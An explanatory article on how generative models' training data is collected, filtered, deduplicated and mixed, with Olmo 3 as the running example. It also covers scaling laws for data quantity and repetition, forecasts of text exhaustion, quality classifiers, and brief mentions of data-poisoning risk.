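# Training data and generative AI: how its supply and quality drive capability, and the security risks of collecting it

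## What are generative models trained on, and how does the data reach them?

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other material on request. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model learns patterns from an enormous collection of examples, called its training data, rather than following rules written by programmers. The amount and quality of those examples partly determine what it can do. Developers gather most of them from sources that strangers can add to and whose owners may object, so the data includes some material that is private, some that is in legal dispute, and some that strangers have planted.

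### Basic terms

A language model processes text as tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may break into several. The whole collection of training data is the training corpus, and developers report its size in tokens, or in images if the model generates images. One complete pass through the corpus is an epoch. Developers often repeat their best text during training, but Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* counts each example only once.

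Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). It is the main example here because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the training data and code along with the finished models, which few developers do.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, and the loss on a text of N tokens is the average:

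loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | all tokens before *i*)

With base-2 logarithms, a model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 1 on that token, and a model that gives it a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of about 10. A lower loss is better. Researchers usually report the average loss over text that the model has not seen.

FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, measure how much computing a training run uses. In 2024, AI21 Labs, a developer of language models, reported using 6 × 10²³ FLOPs for training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the company did not disclose the figure the following year.

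Training has two main parts, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge corpus, and after each batch of text an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of its prediction error. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The resulting model can continue any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant through worked examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and two short stages that followed it took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

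### The route of one web page

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a page on repairing a bicycle's gear hub. Sooner or later, it will be visited by a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows the links on them. A well-behaved crawler first fetches the site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner states which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers can ignore this file because it is only a request and doesn't block access.

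The crawler may belong to an AI developer or to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies a large sample of the web every month and lets anyone download the result. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawl of 7 to 20 August 2026 holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and that about a third of the pages were at addresses new to the archive. If the hobbyist corrects a mistake in September, the August copy keeps the mistake, and a developer who trains on that copy years later gets it too.

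Common Crawl stores each page as the server sent it, with its menus, cookie notices and formatting code. It also supplies a text-only version, about a fifteenth of the size when compressed, but careful developers tend to avoid it. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish language model, rejects this version because it still contains remnants of menus and boilerplate. Both that paper and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, instead use a separate program to extract the main text from the raw records.

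Filtering then removes most of the web pages collected. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. They first applied simple filters: a blocklist of spam and adult addresses, limits on length, symbols and repetition within a page, a search for common spam phrases, and a language detector to remove non-English text. These filters left 38.8 billion documents.

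Deduplication came next. Removing exact copies cut the pool to 12.8 billion documents. A second pass removed near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and left 9.8 billion. A third searched inside the documents for long passages that recurred elsewhere and deleted most occurrences, removing 14% of the remaining text. Repetition wastes computing. It also makes models memorise more, according to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

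If the gear-hub page is still in the dataset, a small classifier assigns it to one of 24 topics and another gives it a quality score. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages in each topic into 20 tiers by score, which gave them 480 groups whose amounts they could set separately. To decide how much of each group to use, and how much code and how many academic papers to add, they trained many very small models of 30 million parameters, each on a different blend. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts test performance from the proportions in the blend. The blend with the best predicted performance had a larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web does. Within a topic, they dropped the lowest-scoring pages and could include the highest-scoring ones up to seven times.

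The final mix was 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% code from GitHub. Mathematical web pages and papers made up nearly all the rest, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together came to 0.04%. The team kept some 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those it started with. That ratio makes the filtering look stricter than it was, because the starting figure counts a page again each time Common Crawl captured it.

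Finally, a program splits the text into tokens and feeds them to the model with the rest of the training data. The model predicts each token, and training adjusts its parameters very slightly. The model does not store the page as a file, but it may memorise passages closely enough to reproduce them.

Image models are trained on pictures paired with captions, which often come from the descriptions that web authors attached to the images. Many public collections contain only the captions and the pictures' web addresses, so each developer has to download the pictures. Whoever controls an address at the time of the download determines which picture the developer receives.

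### Kinds of data, and who can alter them

The open web is the largest of several sources of training data. For security, the most useful fact about each source is who handles its data before training.

| Kind of data | What it is | Who can alter it before training |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | Pages that crawlers copy | Anyone who runs a site, posts on one, edits a wiki or buys a lapsed address |
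| Licensed archives | News, forum posts or pictures under contract | The publisher's staff; on a forum, every past user |
| Books | Scans, publishers' files, copies from file-sharing libraries | Author and publisher, then whoever made the digital copy |
| Code | Public repositories, mostly on GitHub | Anyone with an account, in their own projects; elsewhere, contributors whose changes a maintainer accepts |
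| User conversations | What people type into a developer's products, and their ratings | Any user |
| Paid expert work | Answers, corrections and demonstrations written to order | The hired writers and the firms that supply them |
| Model-written text | New or rewritten material from another model | Whoever controls that model and its instructions, and the authors of any text that it rewrites |
| Automatically checked tasks | Problems with a program that marks the answer | The authors of the problem and of the checking program |

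Some rows describe sources that are less closed than they look. A licence with a discussion forum covers payment, but strangers still wrote the posts. Developers generate model-written text on their own machines, but often start from a web page. Automatically checked tasks often start from public code or public problem sets. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a family of code models whose raw data comes from both GitHub and web archives, and so includes code from anyone who chose to publish some.

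Different kinds of data also enter training at different stages. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer material and chat examples out of the main pretraining run, partly because such data has an outsized effect on test results. They added it just afterwards, in a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens. By their own labels, well over half of that stage was synthetic, meaning a model had written or rewritten it. A document in this stage makes up a much larger share of the data than one among trillions of tokens of web text.

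GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says in its 2024 technology assessment *Artificial Intelligence* that models trained on scraped public sources are especially susceptible to data poisoning, in which someone adds material to the training data to change how the model behaves. The UK government's 2023 assessment, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, listed corrupted training data and the extraction of sensitive training data as new vulnerabilities.

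### Quality and availability

From here on, the quality of a document means how much it improves a model for a given purpose. Well-written text can therefore be low quality for some purposes. When Ettinger and colleagues set their mixing procedure to favour mathematics, coding or question answering, it produced a different blend of data for each.

Nobody can measure this for billions of pages one by one, so developers use stand-ins. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes cleaning as an attempt to keep text that is good "under some notion of quality". For Olmo 3, the team trained a classifier using collections of instructions, chat exchanges and plain-language explanations as examples of good text, and a sample of general web pages as examples of bad text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful answer. The gear-hub guide would probably score well, but a poem or a parish register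 might not.

Researchers can test whole datasets more directly. The Olmo team took a partly trained model and continued training one copy on 5 billion tokens of the candidate data and 5 billion of web text, and another on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The difference in the copies' test results is close to quality as defined above, but it doesn't measure the quality of single documents and holds only for that model and those tests.

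Developers can reach only some of the data that exists, and may use only some of what they can reach. No crawler reaches private letters, for example, and Common Crawl cuts pages off at 5 mebibytes (1 mebibyte before March 2025). The Olmo team's own crawler reached 238 million PDF documents, of which the team kept 108 million after removing duplicates, foreign-language and low-quality files, and documents such as bank statements that their owners never meant to make public. What a developer may use depends on licences, contracts and law. Estimates of this amount differ widely, because someone who accepts only openly licensed text has far less to use than someone who believes the law permits training on any public page.

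### Three senses of "unauthorised"

Complaints about unauthorised collection run together three different things.

A crawler may go against a site's stated wishes, typically by ignoring its robots.txt file. *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for that file, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that these rules "are not a form of access authorization". The Olmo team's PDF crawler identified itself by name, obeyed robots.txt and avoided paywalled pages. Site owners can also object by letter, and Common Crawl publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received.

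Bypassing a technical barrier, such as a login, a paywall or a block on known crawlers, is a different act, but it isn't always clear whether a crawler has done so. Some paywalls send the whole article and then hide it with code that runs in the reader's browser, so a crawler that never runs the code receives the full text without breaking anything. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes a November 2025 investigation in which The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl's archives hold millions of articles that readers normally pay for. Common Crawl called several of the magazine's claims "false and misleading".

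Collection may also break copyright, data protection or computer-misuse law, depending on the country. This sense does not follow from the other two. A crawler can ignore robots.txt without breaking any law, or follow all the site owner's wishes and still copy a novel that someone posted there illegally. Court cases often end without resolving whether the collection was legal. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, paid $1.5 billion to settle a suit by book authors, and the settlement did not decide that question.

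### What developers disclose

Outsiders cannot tell which of these sources most leading models were trained on. The commercial developers that GAO met in 2024 disclosed no details about their training datasets beyond high-level descriptions in their public documentation. Many said only that the data was publicly available on the internet. Almost all detailed public knowledge of data pipelines therefore comes from open projects such as Olmo 3, and outsiders can only guess whether OpenAI or Google filters data in the same way.

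Wan and colleagues score developers out of 100 on what they make public. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Part of that fall may be because the 2025 edition changed its indicators and added companies. Still, IBM scored 95 and xAI 14 on the same test, so a commercial developer can evidently disclose a lot if it chooses to.

Two laws now require AI developers to disclose some information about their training data. In their first filings under California's statute, OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The European Union has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025, and its AI Office gained the power to enforce this requirement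 a year later, according to Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training*. When that power took effect, researchers at Trinity College Dublin had 39 summaries to assess and counted 20 still missing, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Simple searches often failed to find the published summaries, and the researchers found some by accident.

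## How much does more data improve a model, and is it running out?

A larger training corpus makes a model better, and researchers can estimate by how much before training the model. Each doubling of the corpus helps less than the one before, so steady progress takes more and more text. Training sets grew from billions of tokens to trillions within a few years, and researchers began to ask when the text would run out.

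### The Chinchilla law

The standard estimate comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the team fitted. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model the team later trained.

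E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because nobody's next word is fully predictable. A/N^a is the loss added by using a model too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on too little text. Both terms shrink towards zero as the model and dataset grow, but slowly, because the exponents are small. With b at 0.28, halving the data term takes about twelve times as much data.

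Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The model-size term is then 406.4 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.34, or about 0.083. The data term is 410.7 divided by 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28, or about 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.94. (These losses use natural logarithms, so a token to which the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.)

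Doubling the data to 2.8 trillion tokens cuts the data term to 0.134, which lowers the loss by about 0.03. The geometric average of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 14.8%. The doubling removes about an eighth of the loss that training can reduce, since 1.69 of the original 1.94 is a floor that no amount of training can remove.

More data also takes more computing. Training uses roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the model's size has to halve the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that as the budget grows, model size and data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same amount of computing as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. It had a quarter of the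 parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Until then, developers had mostly made models bigger without increasing the amount of training data. One model of that period, MT-NLG, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about half a token per parameter. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that, under the Chinchilla law, a model of that size should be trained on 11 trillion tokens.

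The constants published in the Chinchilla paper were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts, then refitted the formula without five outliers. The paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, as the Chinchilla team confirmed. The published margins of error were implausibly narrow, since they would have required about 600,000 training runs and the team probably had fewer than 500.

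For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the two sets of constants give:

| | Published constants | Besiroglu and colleagues' refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor (E) | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Model-size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Removed by doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.017 |

The refit barely changes the predicted loss, but it lowers the predicted benefit of doubling the data by about 40%. It also supports the advice to train on 20 tokens per parameter better than the original constants did. Those constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, which is not how the team trained Chinchilla.

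Epoch AI, the research organisation where Besiroglu and his co-authors worked, warns in its summary *Chinchilla Scaling* that many results based on the old numbers may need revision, including some of its own. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic errors in another of the original team's three methods, probably the one other researchers have copied most. For models that see each token once, the law's general form has held up better than its constants.

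### What repeated text is worth

The Chinchilla law assumes that every training token is new. Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a developer runs short and trains on the same text again. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and for up to 1,500 epochs, and kept the Chinchilla law but replaced D with a smaller number, the effective data D′:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

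U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value, and the team estimated it at 15.39. Under the formula, each pass over the text teaches the model a fixed fraction less than the previous pass, here about 6% less, so the total it learns from the text approaches a limit.

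| Epochs | Worth, in passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

Four epochs on a trillion tokens are therefore worth about 3.7 trillion fresh ones. A direct comparison supports this estimate, as a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. Many developers took from this a rule of thumb that training on the same data for up to four epochs works almost as well as training on an equal amount of fresh data.

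The ceiling exists because the model learns almost nothing from later passes over the same text. However long training continues, effective data, D′, cannot exceed U × (1 + R*), or about 16.4 times the distinct text. Even that increase reduces the loss less than its size suggests, because the loss formula raises effective data to a small exponent. With the exponent of 0.35 that the team used, unlimited repetition would remove a little under two-thirds of the formula's data term.

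Code can also add to the supply of training data. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the English text with Python code and saw no drop in scores on 19 natural-language tasks. They suggest that a developer could double a corpus by adding code, train on the mixture four times, and get about the same result as with eight times as much unique data as the original corpus.

The team acknowledged a weakness in the fit. Their formula allows the loss to level off but never to rise, yet in some of their runs extra epochs made the model worse. Before fitting the formula, they removed the runs of this kind that they could identify.

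### When repetition does harm

In those runs the model was overfitting, meaning it had learned accidental details of its training text that did not help it predict other text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how good a model they could train on only 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the usual training settings, the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell at first as they added epochs, then rose. Even with the best number of epochs for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

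Regularisation, which means techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, did help. The main one here was weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. Developers usually set it at 0.1, but the best value for the larger models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With this tuning, larger models again outperformed smaller ones, and the loss fell towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.27.

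When the team used larger models and grouped more of them together, they estimated that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. That figure is extrapolated from a few small models and compares limits that nobody has reached. The corpus was also tiny, about one thirty-thousandth the size of Olmo 3's. Some of the gain is achievable in practice, though. The team trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's advantage.

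Several groups have since proposed laws for scarce data that allow for overfitting. The simplest comes from Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They count repeated tokens at full value in the Chinchilla law, then add a penalty:

penalty = P × R × N/U

P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats. It also grows with the size of the model relative to the amount of distinct text, because large models memorise a small corpus more easily. At some point the penalty from another epoch outweighs its benefit.

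This changes the advice on how to use extra computing. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended putting most of it into more epochs, but Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer epochs once enough computing is available. They tested this by training the model that each law predicted would be best for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The model based on the Chinchilla law had 700 million parameters, trained for ten epochs and reached a loss of 3.02. The one based on the effective-data law had 950 million parameters, trained for seven epochs and reached 2.96. The one based on the new law had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three epochs and reached 2.88. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%, which fits Kim and colleagues' earlier results.

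Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise the Chinchilla law on different grounds in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. The law adds a model-size term to a data term, which implies that a shortage of data harms small and large models equally. In their experiments, the harm grew with model size. They also tested a further form of regularisation, where the model predicts the next token while some of the earlier ones are hidden. Adding this to strong weight decay had about the same effect as having 1.3 times as much data.

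A developer who can buy data has to decide how to divide its budget between data and computing. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives a formula for the cheapest combination, given the price of each. The formula separates the number of distinct examples from the total number used in training, and divides the avoidable loss into the parts caused by too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. When data is free, it gives the same answer as the Chinchilla law. As data becomes more expensive, the cheapest combination shifts towards a smaller corpus and more epochs. The formula had the lowest prediction error in 16 of 18 tests on runs with more computing or more data than those used to fit it.

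In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) classify training runs by what limits them. In compute-bound training, further passes over the same text would still lower the loss. In data-bound training, those passes would lower it very little, and the developer needs new text. In model-bound training, the model is too small to benefit much from either.

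Their results weaken the case for the four-epoch rule. They keep the effective-data idea but find that R* falls as models grow and as the number of distinct tokens per parameter rises, rather than staying constant. They extrapolate that the rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained on roughly 20 distinct tokens per parameter, and that larger models should repeat their data less. For a model of Chinchilla's size, their fitted formula gives a ceiling of about 1.6 passes, compared with 16.4 from the older formula. I would not rely much on the exact number, since their largest model had 600 million parameters.

 

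Repetition is much safer when only part of the corpus repeats. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small amount of valuable text, such as German, with plenty of fresh English. The best results on the valuable text came from repeating it up to 15 to 20 times, because the fresh text keeps the model from overfitting to the repeated part. Partial repetition is also closer to what developers do in practice. The Olmo 3 team, for example, repeated only its highest-scoring pages, up to seven times.

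The finding matters most for languages in which model developers are already short of text. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that filtering one large web collection leaves about 100 million tokens each for Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian.

### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed forecast for English and the web as a whole. It estimates how much public text people have written, projects how much the largest training runs will use, and estimates the year in which that use will equal the supply.

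Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of web text from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page in Common Crawl holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. They then gave each input a range instead of a single value, and their simulation produced a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

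They then adjusted the stock for quality and repetition. Much web text is too poor to be useful. Based on two earlier studies of filtering, they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much harm to performance. They also used the effective-data formula to account for training on the same text more than once, which multiplied the stock by up to five. With middling values, their headline estimate is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3, or about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

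About two-thirds of the estimated 300 trillion tokens is the same text counted again, so the distinct usable text is closer to 100 trillion tokens. The repetition factor is also uncertain. If large models gain as little from repetition as Qin and colleagues predict, the effective stock would be well under 200 trillion tokens, though still within the published range. The estimate does not subtract text from websites that block AI crawlers.

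One of the two projections of demand for training data extends the past trend. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years.

The other projection starts from computing. If C is the number of FLOPs in the largest training run, and developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, then the corpus size is:

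D = √(20 × C/6)

This follows from the rule that training takes 6 × N × D FLOPs. The computing-based projection matches the past trend until about 2030, then slows as chips, electricity and money become scarcer. Villalobos and colleagues weighted the two projections equally. Their median estimate is that a single training run will use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Such a run would need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs, about 85,000 times what Chinchilla used.

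Developers could use up the stock of text sooner, because many deliberately train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run for each user, and the savings can cover the extra training. The forecasters call this overtraining and measure it as a multiple of the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Meta's Llama 3-70B was overtrained by a factor of 10. If developers overtrained their largest models by a factor of 5, they would use up the stock by 2027, and at a factor of 100 by 2025.

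Using up the stock would not stop progress at once, because developers could still train larger models on the same data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would bring gains equal to about a hundredfold increase in computing before levelling off. They also estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but most of this text is private and scattered among competing companies, and using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write does not scale either, since ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The researchers see more promise in model-written text and in methods that learn more from the same data.

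### Can the forecast be judged yet?

Disclosed corpus sizes have grown quickly. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. Olmo 3 used fewer in 2025, up to 5.9 trillion, but JoyAI-LLM Flash described a corpus of 20.7 trillion in 2026.

If the largest corpora had kept growing at their past rate from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would reach about 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. JoyAI-LLM Flash's 20.7 trillion tokens are about a third of the 2026 figure and about a fifth of the distinct usable text. This is weak evidence that growth has slowed, because the companies that spend most on training do not say how much text they use, so 20.7 trillion is only a lower bound on the largest corpus in use. Even in 2024, the forecasters had to infer the size of GPT-4's training set, about 13 trillion tokens, from its estimated computing. Corpora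 can also include model-written text, which the forecast does not count in the stock.

It is too early to judge the forecast. The period it covers has only just begun, and its median year is 2028, so even if it is right, we would expect no sign of exhaustion in 2026. Even in 2028, outsiders may not be able to tell whether a training run has used most of the usable web unless the leading companies disclose more.

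The date when data runs out depends partly on how fast computing grows. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by 3%. Under the square-root rule, fourfold growth in computing means twice as much data each year, which would take the largest corpora from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion around 2029. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew only that fast, the date would be about 2031, and both dates are inside the window.

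An earlier version of the forecast, made by the same group in 2022, wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It assumed a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. The group abandoned that prediction after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web text could match or beat books and scientific papers as training data, which raised the estimated stock about fivefold, and that models could train on the same text several times, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. Almost none of the increase came from people writing more. The current estimate could change just as much if researchers again revise their view of which text is usable.

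### What loss leaves out

All these laws predict loss, but users care about whether a model can answer their questions or fix their code. Models with lower loss are usually better at such tasks. Chinchilla, which had a better balance of size and data than Gopher, also scored higher on exam-style questions. Kim and colleagues' best group of models beat their best model without the extra regularisation by an average of 9% on three standard tests.

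A small change in average loss can hide large changes in particular abilities. The hidden-token method of Xu and colleagues lowered the loss of their largest model by 0.03, about what the published Chinchilla constants predict from doubling Chinchilla's data. The model's score rose by 10.2 points on a test of yes-or-no questions and by 2.2 points on a science test, while two of the eight measures did not improve. The new model also did much better on 6.6% of individual tokens and much worse on 5.4%.

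A model with a lower loss can still perform worse on tasks. In the comparison with 500 million distinct tokens, the model chosen using the effective-data law had a loss of 2.96, against 3.02 for the one chosen using the Chinchilla law. Lovelace and colleagues tested both models on 19 language-understanding tasks, and the one with the lower loss made slightly larger errors.

Loss also depends on the text used to measure it, so it is a poor way to compare models trained on different kinds of data. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore switched from loss to task scores when they mixed code with English. As soon as they added code, scores jumped on two of the tasks, which were turning structured data into sentences and solving a set of simple reasoning puzzles.

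## Does better data make a better model?

The scaling laws measure training data by the number of tokens, regardless of content. But developers discard most of the web before training because they expect a model to learn more from a page of clear explanation than from a page of advertisements. Experiments with small and medium-sized models support this. However, a 2026 study found that larger models did best on unfiltered text, provided they trained on it for long enough.

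### What each cleaning step adds

Researchers measure the effect of a cleaning step by training two models that differ only in whether their data went through it. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained more than 70 models while building FineWeb, a set of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, so that only the data could change, and gave other researchers 240 trillion tokens of raw web text to select from.

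The first gain comes from better text extraction. Li and colleagues scored models on 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. A model trained on Common Crawl's own text-only files scored 20.7. When the team extracted the text from the raw pages instead, the same kind of model scored 24.1 or 24.5, depending on the extraction tool.

Penedo and colleagues next kept pages that a language detector scored at 0.65 or more for English and applied existing rules against repetitive text, which left 36 trillion tokens. To find more rules, they later compared a good dataset with a bad one on more than 50 simple statistics, and they kept three rules. These drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about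 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. The rules are crude, and the last one would remove a page of poetry with short lines.

To find near-copies without comparing billions of pages pair by pair, Penedo and colleagues used MinHash, a method that reduces each page to a short list of numbers, here 112. To get each number, a program hashes every five-word sequence on the page and keeps the smallest result. Two pages then get the same number with probability s, the share of their sequences that they have in common. The numbers form 14 groups of 8, and two pages count as duplicates if they agree on all 8 in any group. The chance of that is:

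P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Pages that share half their sequences match about 5% of the time. The rate rises to 77% for pages that share three-quarters and almost 100% for pages that share nine-tenths.

Removing more duplicates does not always help. The team first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, working from newest to oldest. This cut the dataset to 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the model. It removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls. In one that the team examined, the remaining text was worse than the deleted text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. A page that stays online for years turns up in many crawls, so an old crawl kept only the pages that never appeared again. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced a clearly better model.

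### How a quality classifier ranks pages

A quality classifier, like the one for Olmo 3, learns to tell a small pile of good documents from a random sample of the web. It works from a list of numbers that represents each document's content, and gives any new page a score between 0 and 1. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier would give page x the score:

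score(x) = g(x) / (g(x) + w(x))

Here g(x) is how common such pages are among the good examples, and w(x) is how common they are on the web. If step-by-step answers make up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web, they score 0.95. If news reports make up 5% of the good examples and 10% of the web, they score only 0.33, even though the good examples contain more news reports than step-by-step answers. To keep the top 10% of pages, the developer scores a sample of the web, finds the score that 90% of those pages fall below, and discards every page under it.

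Li and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing pages. With rules alone, their model scored 27.5. Keeping the pages with the best incoming links lowered the score to 26.1, and asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6. The best method was fastText, a very simple classifier based on words and pairs of words, which scored 30.2.

The choice of good examples mattered more than the choice of filtering method. In tests with a larger model, using Wikipedia as the good examples gave a score of 35.7, while using a mixture of instruction-and-answer data and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum gave 41.0. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score to 38.7, so stricter filtering also helped. Human judgements of quality were a poor guide to which pages would improve the model.

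Such a filter may not select web pages that resemble the good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with models of 350 million parameters. As they tightened the filter, scores on a test of school science questions generally rose, but the models often became worse at predicting the good examples. With two of the example sets, strict filtering led to worse predictions than no filtering.

This happens because w(x) is in the denominator, so anything common on the web scores lower, including good examples that look like ordinary web pages. The team sorted one set of good examples into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions for the top group and made them much worse for the bottom one. The filter works mainly by removing noise, and the good examples guide its direction.

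In one experiment, the team took the top 20% of a web corpus as a new "good" set, large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. Another reached 53.8% after training on the 1% of pages that ranked highest when the filter used this set as its example of good data. The team takes this as evidence that filtering can beat collecting more good data. But the second model's data was also selected more strictly, at 1% rather than 20%, which may explain part of the gain.

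Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a harder test of quality, in which training on the cleaner data must make a model better even at predicting the dirtier data. When they made text dirtier by scrambling the words in some documents, the cleaner versions mostly passed, but text chosen by a classifier did not. They conclude that a classifier's score measures how well the data suits common benchmarks, which is narrower than quality in general.

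### The claims for curated data

Developers were already filtering web text with classifiers when OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, and two large public studies measured the benefit in 2024. In one, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly filtered web text with some mathematics and code. It scored 64% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. It beat the best earlier model with public training data by 6.6 points and took 40% less computing to train. Meta's Llama 3, at a similar size, scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much computing as Li's model.

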